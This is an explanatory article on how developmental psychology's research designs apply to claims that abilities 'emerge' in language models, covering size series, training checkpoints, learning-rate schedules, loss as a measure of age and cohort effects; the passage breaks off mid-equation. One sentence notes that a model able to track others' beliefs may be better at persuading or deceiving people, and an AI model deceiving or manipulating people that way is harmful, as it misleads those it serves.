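# What developmental psychology methods can and cannot show about how abilities emerge in language models

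## Studying change over time in children and in language models

Developmental psychology studies how and why people change as they get older. Much of it concerns children, including when they begin to grasp grammar, number or other people's beliefs, and in what order. Researchers now ask similar questions about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They compare small models with large ones, old releases with new ones and half-trained models with finished ones, and they often describe the differences as growth, saying that an ability "develops" or "emerges". Only some of these comparisons can support such a description, and identifying them requires some knowledge of how developers build models and how psychologists compare people of different ages.

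### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which can be a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The parameters start out random, and so do the predictions. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. One batch and one adjustment make a training step.

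Pythia is a set of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each, at roughly two million tokens per step. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, rises with both the parameters and the tokens. Children hear far less language. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a five-year-old has heard at most roughly 60 million words, compared with 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

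Most models that the public uses have also gone through post-training, in which the developer trains the pretrained model further on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. A pretrained model continues a text, while a post-trained one usually follows instructions, so it matters which one a researcher tested.

During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues released 154 for each Pythia model: one from before the first step, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one for every thousand steps. Every run also has a random seed, a number that determines its chance elements, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can turn out differently, a little like twins with the same upbringing. Training is expensive, so many studies use only one run of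 each kind. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares several designs with one seed for each, and notes that its error bands therefore do not estimate variation across training runs.

Researchers test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The well-known benchmark MMLU covers 57 subjects, from history to mathematics. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model that has learned nothing relevant still scores about as well as random guessing, and researchers look for scores clearly above that level.

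### How psychologists study change with age

In the textbook chapter *Descriptive and Explanatory Designs*, Skinner and Dancis distinguish describing what changes in development, how and when, from explaining why it changes. Age is part of the description. Knowland, Purser and Thomas (2015) point out in *Cross-Sectional Methodologies in Developmental Psychology* that getting older does not directly improve test scores. Maturation and experience improve them, and age is correlated with both.

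Even describing how people change with age is hard, because they grow older during a particular period of history. A person's age is the year of the test minus the year of birth. When any one of these three quantities is fixed, the other two can only change together. The table, shortened from an example by Skinner and Dancis, gives the ages of three groups of people at three dates.

| Year of birth | Age in 1960 | Age in 1970 | Age in 1980 |
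|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1940 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 1930 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

A cross-sectional design tests people of different ages in the same year. It is quick and cheap, but it makes the effects of age hard to isolate. In a study run in 1960, the 30-year-olds were born in 1930 and the 10-year-olds in 1950, so they grew up with different schools and different events. If their scores differ, the reason may be age or it may be a cohort effect, a difference due to when and under what conditions people grew up. The people also differ in ways unrelated to age or cohort, such as attention or general intelligence, which the researcher may not have measured. The main limitation is that each person is tested only once, so researchers don't observe anyone changing.

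A longitudinal design tests the same people repeatedly. The researcher can therefore observe change directly, and comparing each person with themselves controls for many stable differences between people. However, the study takes as long as the development it follows, some participants drop out (rarely at random), and practice at the test can raise later scores. Society also changes as the participants age, so a rise in scores between 1960 and 1980 may be partly due to those changes.

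The time-lag design compares people of the same age tested in different years, as in the diagonal of 30s. Masche and van Dulmen describe it alongside the other two designs in their account of a general model of developmental research that K. Warner Schaie proposed in 1965. It can show that the 30-year-olds of 1980 outscore those of 1960, but not how anyone developed between the ages of 10 and 30.

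Sequential designs combine cross-sectional and longitudinal designs. Skinner and Dancis recommend starting with a cross-section and then following every group in it for several rounds, so that every group is measured in every round. People born in 1940 and people born in 1950 both go from age 20 to 30, a decade apart. If they change in the same way, the cohort probably matters little, and the researcher can join the groups' short age spans into one long one. In the full example, eight groups followed for twenty years cover the ages from 10 to 100.

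All four designs depend on the distinction between change within an individual and differences between individuals, which the chapter *Cross-Sectional, Longitudinal, and Retrospective Designs* treats as central to the field. Most problems with claims about models come from mistaking one for the other.

### Three ways to line up models

Developers usually release models in families that share a design and a name. A size series consists of separately trained models from one family that differ mainly in their number of parameters, such as the eight Pythia models. It resembles a cross-sectional study, since each model is a different individual measured once. The match is loose because a six-year-old will become a ten-year-old, but a model with 70 million parameters never becomes one with 12 billion. Model researchers do have one advantage, which is that they can give every model the same data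 in the same order, as was done with Pythia. No psychologist has that much control over children's upbringing.

A checkpoint series is a set of copies of one model, saved at successive points in a single training run. It most closely resembles a longitudinal study, because it tracks change in the same model over time. Researchers can plot the model's trajectory, the curve of its score against the length of training. Unlike children in a longitudinal study, checkpoints never drop out, and testing a saved copy doesn't change it, so researchers can test the checkpoints in any order. The comparison is imperfect because training steps are not equivalent to years and developers may change the training data partway through. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows OLMo 3, an openly released model, through three successive stages of training.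 A change in score between two stages may come from more training or from different training data, just as a child's progress may come from being a year older or from changing schools.

A version series consists of a developer's successive releases. It most resembles a time-lag study, because each release is a new model made later than the last, but this is the loosest of the three matches. A time-lag study holds age constant, whereas a new release usually differs from the last in size, amount of training and methods at once, and often in training data too.

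Researchers can combine series of checkpoints from different models, as psychologists combine cohorts in a sequential design. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about twenty checkpoints from each of a range of models, including three sizes of OLMo 2, one size of the newer OLMo 3 and three sizes of the older Pythia. The three sizes of OLMo 2 allow a comparison of scale within a family. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter models of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 at the same number of training tokens is much closer to a true time-lag comparison than comparing two finished products.

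### What "emergent" means

Much of the interest in how models develop goes back to a survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which compared models of different sizes. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. To find such abilities, they looked for tasks on which models scored near chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. On a benchmark of two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

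Each point on their graphs is a separate model, so the line joining the points does not show how any single model changed over time, though it is easily mistaken for a growth curve.

The model size at which performance starts to rise also depends on more than the ability being tested. Wei and colleagues stressed that better training data, for example, might lower it. One of their cases shows the risk of reading too much into a model's failure. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters.

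The one-line definition does not mention speed, although Wei and colleagues did describe the typical curve as a phase transition, flat until a critical threshold and then rising. Later accounts add speed to the definition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, contrasts emergent abilities with gradual improvement, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as appearing "suddenly", then reports that others dispute this. It is clearer to call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller or earlier models and present in larger or later ones, and to treat how abruptly it appears as a separate question.

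### Four claims that need different evidence

A researcher who says that an ability has emerged may mean only that it appeared, or may also be claiming to know when, how abruptly or why. A study using the false-belief task shows how much these claims can differ. In this task, a character leaves an object in one place, someone else moves it, with or without the character's knowledge, and children say where the character will look for it. When the character doesn't know about the move, children who can keep another person's mistaken belief in mind choose the old place. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave 192 short passages of this kind to checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the old place and the new one.

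Overall accuracy rose above chance in the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but stayed at chance in the smallest OLMo 2 model and in every Pythia model. On passages where the character held a false belief, the two successful models beat chance at the end of the main stage of pretraining only if the last sentence contained a cue such as "thinks". Without the cue, they did worse than chance. So although their overall accuracy improved, it is much less clear whether they developed an understanding of belief.

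To say when an ability emerges, researchers need to define its onset, the first point at which a model passes a set criterion, and choose an axis to place it on, such as training time or model size. Rivière and colleagues could place the onset late in the first stage of pretraining because they had checkpoints. A series of models of different sizes would have shown them only the size of the smallest model that passes, not when in its training it began to pass.

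How abruptly the ability appears to arrive depends on how closely spaced the checkpoints are and on the scoring. Some of the 13-billion-parameter model's scores shifted suddenly late in pretraining, but the researchers marked each passage only as right or wrong. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute many apparent jumps to this kind of scoring.

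Rivière and colleagues found that size helped only in combination with a large amount of training text, and concluded that neither is enough alone. The conclusion is plausible, and the larger OLMo 2 models did improve as their token counts rose. The contrast with Pythia is weaker support because the Pythia models come from a different developer and an earlier generation, and were trained on different data as well as on about a tenth as many tokens. Isolating a cause requires changing one thing and training again. Biderman and colleagues did this to study gender bias. They retrained Pythia models after switching most of the masculine pronouns in the last part of the training text to feminine ones, and bias fell on the benchmark they had chosen.

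### What depends on the answers

One scientific question is how children manage with so much less language than models, which receive up to a hundred thousand times as much by Frank's figures. An account of what models learn, when, and from what input could help answer it. False-belief studies bear on an older dispute about how much children learn about other minds from language alone. A model trained only on text is a useful test case, provided its scores measure what they appear to measure.

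Studying how abilities develop during training might help developers anticipate dangerous ones. Rivière and colleagues want sound tests partly because a model that tracks what other people believe may be better at persuading or deceiving them. If some abilities are absent from every small model but present in a large one, developers can't infer much about the next larger model from not finding them in small ones. A developer who knew when in training an ability tends to appear could test checkpoints around that point, and one who knew why could try to alter the training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues for studying models during training because audits of a finished model can only find existing problems, whereas researchers who watch the training might catch precursors. This approach is still mostly at the research stage and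 is not yet a working safeguard.

Frank (2023) made the best-known argument for bringing in developmental psychologists, in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*. Frank observed that models do remarkable things while nobody knows what abstractions lie behind their behaviour. Infant researchers have long faced the same difficulty, since they cannot ask a baby how it reached an answer. Frank proposed that their methods, alongside the usual computational techniques, could help researchers work out what models represent. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), which reports tests of LaMDA adapted from classic experiments with children, names two of these methods. One is to use new materials, so that the answer cannot come from past experience. The other is to add control conditions that a child could pass or fail by simple association. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary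 task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, later adopted a third idea, that a test can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

These methods test what a mind can do at one moment. The LaMDA study applied them to a finished model, so no matter how good its controls were, it could not show how LaMDA came to answer as it did. To find that out, researchers also need psychologists' designs for comparing individuals across time, which require a measure of age.

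## What counts as age in a language model

Researchers can use a child's age to put that child's states in order and to compare different children, because a year is equally long for all of them. No single quantity serves both purposes for language models. The main candidates are parameter count, release date, number of training tokens, training compute, and prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

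### Five candidate measures

The number of parameters is the worst measure of age. It can rank different models, but it usually cannot distinguish an earlier state of a model from a later one, because it stays the same throughout training except in a few experimental methods that add layers. Size still features in comparisons with human ages. *CogLM* (2024), which tests models with tasks based on Jean Piaget's theory of cognitive development, puts GPT-4 on a level with 20-year-olds and names parameter count as one of two key factors in the results. *CogLM* tested no model at different stages of training, a limitation it acknowledges, so it provides no evidence of a model passing through the earlier ages.

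The ranking also depends on which parameters the researcher counts. Embeddings, the parameters that store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, make up a large share of a small model. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters, but only 19 million without embeddings. The largest is about 170 times its size by total parameters and about 600 times its size without embeddings. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses.

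Ordering models by release date also usually compares different models rather than stages of one model. OLMo 3.1 is an exception. The Allen Institute for AI released a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as part of OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute then continued the last phase of training for another 21 days and released the result as OLMo 3.1, so the two releases are an earlier and a later state of one model. The release dates alone don't show this, and commercial developers rarely disclose how much compute or which new methods went into a release.

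The number of tokens a model has seen comes closest to chronological age. It only rises during a training run, so researchers can use it to put a model's checkpoints in order and to compare models that have seen equal amounts of text. Evanson (2023), in *Language acquisition*, tested 48 GPT-2 models throughout their training and compared the order in which they learned language skills with the order in 54 children aged between 18 months and six years. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses tokens to compare models from several developers. However, equal counts do not guarantee equal experience, because developers split text into tokens in different ways and some models see the same text more than once. For example, Biderman and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the data for a second set of Pythia models. This left 207 billion tokens, so the models went through the data about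 one and a half times to reach 300 billion.

Within one training run, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so both measures put checkpoints in the same order. The orders can differ only when comparing models of different sizes.

Prediction loss measures attainment. Researchers calculate it by taking the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a large body of text and averaging the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The loss falls, with some fluctuation, as a model trains. It is more like mental age, the age at which an average child earns a given test score, than chronological age.

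### Two models with the same compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study from OpenAI. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor of 6 covers both parts of a training step. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

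Training the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 2.2 × 10²² operations. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 2.6 trillion tokens to use as many. The Pythia model of that size was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the 12-billion-parameter model had used as much compute as that entire training run about an eighth of the way through its own.

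| Model | Tokens seen | Operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, after about 17,000 steps | 35 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 3 |
| Pythia 1.4B, finished | 300 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 210 |
| Pythia 12B, finished | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 25 |
| Hypothetical 1.4B model | 2.6 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | 1,800 |

The last two models in the table are the same age only if age is measured by training compute. The smaller one was trained on nearly nine times as much text, and the difference is even larger relative to model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio that produces the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, a figure from DeepMind's 2022 study of its model Chinchilla. The 12-billion-parameter model is close to that ratio. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is far beyond it, as many small models now are, because developers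 train them for longer than is efficient to get a good model that is cheap to run.

Comparing models at equal compute is a sensible way to decide which one makes better use of a given amount of compute. It is a poor way to match them by age, because a large model trained on little text can use as much compute as a small model trained on much more.

### What spoils a size series

In an ideal size series, the models would differ only in their number of parameters, but developers who want every model to be as useful as possible have little reason to produce such a series. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, report training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 4.05 trillion tokens, the 13-billion one on 5.6 trillion and the 32-billion one on 6.6 trillion. The largest model had the most text but the least for its size, about 210 tokens per parameter compared with 580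 for the 7-billion one. If it passes a test that the 7-billion one fails, either its size or the extra 2.5 trillion tokens could be the reason.

It also matters whether the models have reached the same phase of training. OLMo 2 models go through a long first phase, mostly on web text, and a short second phase on selected data. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 58.9 on ten benchmarks after the first phase and 68.3 after the second. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 after both phases, so it would seem more capable than the larger model if the larger one were tested after only the first phase.

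Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, is harder to detect from outside. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on ordinary text, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model partly on the larger model's answers. The small model's scores now depend on what the large one learned, as if the ten-year-olds in a cross-sectional study had coached the six-year-olds for the test. If both models can do long division, the series does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model would have learned it from ordinary text alone.

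OLMo 3 is a milder case. In the second phase of its training, the developers used worked reasoning written by other companies' models, including QwQ, Gemini and GPT-4.1. When Ettinger and colleagues tested one such collection in a short training run, it raised a maths score by about 14 points. Both sizes of OLMo 3 received the same mixture, so they can still be compared fairly in this respect. Comparing OLMo 3 with Pythia is unfair because Pythia's training text predates the models that wrote this material.

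Pythia avoids most of these problems by design. Biderman and colleagues trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same order and with the same batch size, although smaller models usually get smaller batches. At any given step, every model has therefore been trained on exactly the same text, which makes some comparisons much easier to interpret. After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data, while the smaller models mostly did not. Different training data cannot explain this contrast.

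Even Pythia does not isolate size completely. The learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, was about eight times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. And because all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, they are the same age by that measure but not by tokens per parameter, which was more than 4,000 for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

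### Midway checkpoints and the learning rate

A checkpoint series avoids the problem of comparing different individuals, but the learning rate creates another one. Developers commonly raise the rate during a brief warm-up and then lower it along a cosine curve. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives the formula for the rate η at step t of a run planned to last T steps:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

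Halfway through a cosine schedule, the learning rate is midway between its highest and lowest values. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model began on a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion tokens, with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a final rate of 0.3 × 10⁻⁴. At 2.5 trillion tokens, its learning rate was about 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. If the run had been planned to stop there, the rate would have been 0.3 × 10⁻⁴, less than a fifth as high.

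*Survey of Optimizers* compares training to movement along a river valley. A high learning rate means large steps, which carry the model quickly along the valley but also keep it bouncing between the steep walls. Lowering the rate lets it settle. A midway checkpoint has not settled yet, so it does worse than a model of the same size that has finished training on the same number of tokens.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that the best model at any given step was always the one whose cosine schedule ended at that step. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) compared checkpoints from longer runs with separately tuned runs planned to stop at the same points. The checkpoints had substantially higher loss at both model sizes tested.

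This kind of mistake has had practical consequences. The 2020 study from OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.71. A developer following this advice with ten times the compute would train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the researchers had extrapolated from the early part of many runs, which biased their results towards large models with short training. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), matched the schedule to the length of each run. It led to the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which implies that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. Differences in counting parameters may also have contributed to the disagreement, since the OpenAI researchers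 left out embeddings and DeepMind's included them.

Walsh and colleagues came across the problem when choosing a learning rate for OLMo 2. They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with different peak rates. The higher rates gave lower loss at first, but the lower rates eventually did better. The researchers then took four of the models after 300 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero over another 50 billion. All four ended with nearly the same loss. Anyone who compared the models earlier could have mistaken a temporary effect of the learning rate for a lasting difference in what the models had learned.

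One remedy is to copy the model at each point of interest, lower the copy's learning rate to zero and test the copy. Ettinger and colleagues say they could do this for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model but that it took far too much compute for the 32-billion one. For that model they averaged the parameters of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, an approximation that needs less compute. The developers of LLM-jp-4 planned for such tests from the start. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main run with a constant learning rate and side branches on which the rate falls to zero whenever the developers need a finished model. The branches share a main run, so their scores are much easier to compare.

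The results still depend on choices researchers make. In the LLM-jp-4 trials, lowering the learning rate over a longer period kept producing better models, so the branches are comparable only if researchers treat them alike. The best constant rate may also depend on how long the run will be. And each branch is a separate model that split from the main run at a different point, so the branches are not successive states of one model.

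### Changes of data, merged models and post-training

Developers often save their best data for the end of pretraining and lower the learning rate at the same time, so a rise in scores at that point has at least two possible causes. To separate them, Walsh and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 4 trillion tokens and trained copies on 50 billion more, lowering the learning rate to zero each time but varying the data. The table gives the average score on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks and the score on 200 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems.

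| Further training | Multiple choice | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 28.5 |
| Same data as before, lowered rate | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| Better web text and maths, lowered rate | 75.7 | 52.0 |

Most of the improvement in multiple choice came without any new kind of data, so that part of the rise is little evidence of what the better data taught the model. The maths score, by contrast, did not rise when the researchers lowered the learning rate and kept the old data. It fell from 28.5 to 27.0, a difference of only three questions. Adding maths to better web text raised it to 52.0, but adding instructions and question-and-answer pairs instead of maths raised it to 46.0, so much of the gain did not depend on the maths sources.

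On a graph of scores against tokens, a change in training data can look like a sudden gain or loss of ability. At the very end of training, OLMo 3's developers switched the 7-billion-parameter model to a mixture rich in maths, code and worked reasoning at 5.9 trillion tokens, then switched again at 6 trillion to include many long documents. Its average score on a group of maths benchmarks rose from 23.5 at 5.9 trillion tokens to 59.8 at 6 trillion, then fell to 54.4 at 6.05 trillion.

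The leap was also not inevitable at that age. Ettinger and colleagues tried several data mixtures for the second phase, each for 100 billion tokens. The model scored 27.5 in maths with a mixture that left out maths, code and reasoning, and 60.8 with one that concentrated on them. The second model did worse on general multiple-choice questions, scoring 69.6 compared with 78.1. Two models trained on the same number of tokens can therefore have quite different strengths, depending on what they were trained on last.

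Some finished models are made by averaging models from several training runs, so they are not a later state of any one run. To produce the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the developers trained three copies through the second phase with the data in different orders, then averaged their parameters. Even the final model's age in tokens depends on a counting convention. Ettinger and colleagues list each copy at 4.05 trillion tokens and the average at 4.15 trillion, because they add together the second-phase tokens from all three copies.

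Post-training makes tokens an even less useful measure of age. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the developer's software adjusts it according to how good they are, so the amount of text it has processed no longer describes its training well. Post-training can also change scores greatly. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 43.8 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, before post-training, and OLMo 3.1, its post-trained reasoning version, scored 96.2. The testing conditions differed, so training may not explain the whole gap, but it would make little sense to place both models on the same curve of scores against tokens.

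### Loss as a common axis

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing models by their pretraining loss rather than by tokens or compute, which mean different things for models of different sizes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, saved checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Scores plotted against loss fell on the same curves for all three sizes, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

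This could have been an artefact of comparing unfinished models, so Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended when its training did. These mostly fell on the same curves. This makes sense because a learning rate that is still high worsens both the loss and the scores, which moves a checkpoint along the curve more than away from it.

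On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% on average (geometric mean). Du and colleagues suggested redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. The evidence for the 2.2 threshold comes mainly from the three long runs, because the 28 smaller models never got far above chance on those four benchmarks.

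Their account also explains why such abilities seem to depend on size. For a fixed number of tokens, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants estimated from data. If an ability appears only when loss is below some value η, it will appear only in models with more than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. A size series would show a clear minimum size for the ability, but the minimum would fall if the developer trained all the models on more text.

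### Where loss fails to predict scores

Loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues kept both the same, and note that loss values from models trained on different data are not directly comparable. If age were measured by loss alone, OLMo 2 would look younger than its predecessor, because a change in its data raised its training loss. Yet the finished 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for its predecessor.

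Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring every model's loss on the same text and dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) did so for models of several sizes, trained with different strategies for expanding a limited supply of data, and again found that scores followed a single curve. On the hardest benchmarks, though, the models scored so close to chance that the researchers measured how well the models predicted the correct answer instead of how often they gave it. For those benchmarks, the study shows only that one kind of loss predicts another, which is a weaker result.

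In other studies, too, lower loss did not always come with better scores. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on the benchmarks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the models within each group differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at every step. Lower loss usually went with better scores after further training on reasoning tasks, but in three of the five groups some models with lower loss scored worse. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports that two models of 130 million parameters with slightly different losses averaged 41.7 and 42.0 on seven benchmarks.

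The last case is weak evidence, since the difference in loss was tiny and models that small often score close to chance. These cases don't overturn the finding of Du and colleagues, who studied models of similar design without further training, but they do limit what equal loss can show. Two models with the same loss will probably have similar average scores if they share a design and similar training data. Otherwise, loss is at best a rough guide to their average scores.

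Loss also has a limit as a measure of age that better measurement would not remove. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out that loss falls smoothly while a model acquires quite different skills at different times. Loss averages over all of these skills, as mental age does, and children with a mental age of six may be five or eight years old. Similarly, a larger model generally needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so different models reach a loss of 2.2 at different points in training. If an ability always appears at that loss, researchers know what level of general attainment it goes with, but they still have to check a particular model's checkpoints and count tokens to say when that model acquired it.

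## Cohort effects: changed training data between model generations

Two models from different generations can have the same number of parameters and be trained on the same number of tokens. The developer of the newer one had different text to choose from, newer training methods and a better idea of which benchmarks people would use. If the newer model scores higher, its developer may have made the same amount of training more effective, or may only have prepared the model better for the test. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they compared adults born decades apart.

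### Age, period and cohort

Schaie's 1965 model explains a person's test score by their age, their cohort and the period in which they took the test. A cohort effect, such as that of longer schooling, is limited to people born at about the same time, whereas a period effect, such as growing familiarity with tests, changes everyone's scores at a given date.

Suppose that in 2020 a group of 60-year-olds scores 10 points lower on a test than a group of 30-year-olds. This looks like decline with age. Researchers then find records of 30-year-olds who took the same test in 1990.

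| Year of birth | Year of test | Age | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1990 | 30 | 91 |
| 1960 | 2020 | 60 | 90 |
| 1990 | 2020 | 30 | 100 |

Thirty-year-olds in 2020 scored 9 points higher than 30-year-olds in 1990, a gain of 3 points per decade of birth. This cohort effect accounts for 9 of the 10 points between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds in 2020. Ageing accounts for the other point, which fits the drop from 91 to 90 in the group born in 1960.

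A different explanation fits equally well. Perhaps year of birth makes no difference, ageing from 30 to 60 lowers scores by 10 points, and something about the period raised everyone's score by 9 points between 1990 and 2020. The group born in 1960 would then have lost 10 points and gained 9, and would again have ended at 90.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose that each extra year of age adds *a* points, each later year of birth adds *c*, and each later year of testing adds *p*. Since the year of the test is the year of birth plus age,

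score = constant + *a* × age + *c* × birth + *p* × (birth + age)
= constant + (*a* + *p*) × age + (*c* + *p*) × birth

The data can determine only the two sums in brackets. A longitudinal study measures *a* + *p*, a time-lag study measures *c* + *p*, and a cross-sectional study measures *a* − *c*, which is the difference between the other two. To separate *a*, *p* and *c*, researchers need outside knowledge, such as a good reason to think that *p* is zero. The problem affects only steady trends, so researchers could still recognise a period effect if scores dropped at every age in a single year.

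In 1968, Paul Baltes argued that the three quantities in Schaie's model (age, cohort and time of measurement) cannot count as three separate causes, because any two of them fix the third. He thought researchers should describe their data by age and cohort alone. In a 1975 paper, Schaie and Baltes agreed to keep such descriptions separate from explanations of why scores change.

Schaie had by then spent almost two decades on the Seattle Longitudinal Study, which began in 1956 with 500 members of a health plan, aged from their early twenties to about 70. Every seven years, the researchers retested as many as they could and added new participants. Cross-sectional comparisons suggested that many abilities start to decline in early adulthood. But Schaie reported in *The Course of Adult Intellectual Development* (1994) that the longitudinal data showed no reliable average decline before age 60,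 although every ability had declined by 74.

Differences between cohorts accounted for much of the discrepancy, and their direction depended on the ability. Inductive reasoning improved by more than a standard deviation between people born in the late nineteenth century and those born in the 1960s. Number skill peaked among people born around 1924 and fell in later cohorts. A cross-sectional study of people born after 1924 would therefore exaggerate the decline of reasoning with age and understate the decline of number skill.

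### Frozen models and repeated recipes

Language model researchers can, in principle, avoid this problem. A model's parameters do not change after training, so a researcher can test models from 2022 and 2026 on the same day, with the same questions and software. This removes most period effects. A model's age, measured in training tokens, is also independent of the calendar because a developer can stop training at any point.

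Researchers can create new models of an old generation by repeating its training recipe. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that mixed recipes and data from different years. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published model design, with that year's training methods, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 design with 2025 text, as if psychologists could send the children of 1960 to the schools of 2020. The essay attributes most of the progress to data. However, the experiment covered only pretraining, and its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a tenth of what the smallest Pythia model took. Better methods may matter more in large models.

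Developers tend to change many things at once between the models they release. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists Meta's small Llama models among many others. The 7-billion-parameter Llama of February 2023 was trained on 1 trillion tokens, the Llama 2 model of the same size on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model of April 2024 on 15 trillion. Meta also changed the mixture of text. A rise in scores across these three models could therefore come from more training, different training data or both.

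### Newer and older models with the same compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied why newer models do better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. They tested 56 base models (models that have only been pretrained) dating from 2021 to mid-2024, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began to describe new training practices around then. The developers of Qwen put instructions and answers into the pretraining text, while those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures after extensive trials of how the mixture affected benchmark scores. The researchers call all of these practices "training on the test task", meaning that developers use what they know about a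 benchmark's task during training. This doesn't have to involve any actual test questions, and the researchers don't consider it cheating.

To compare the generations, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

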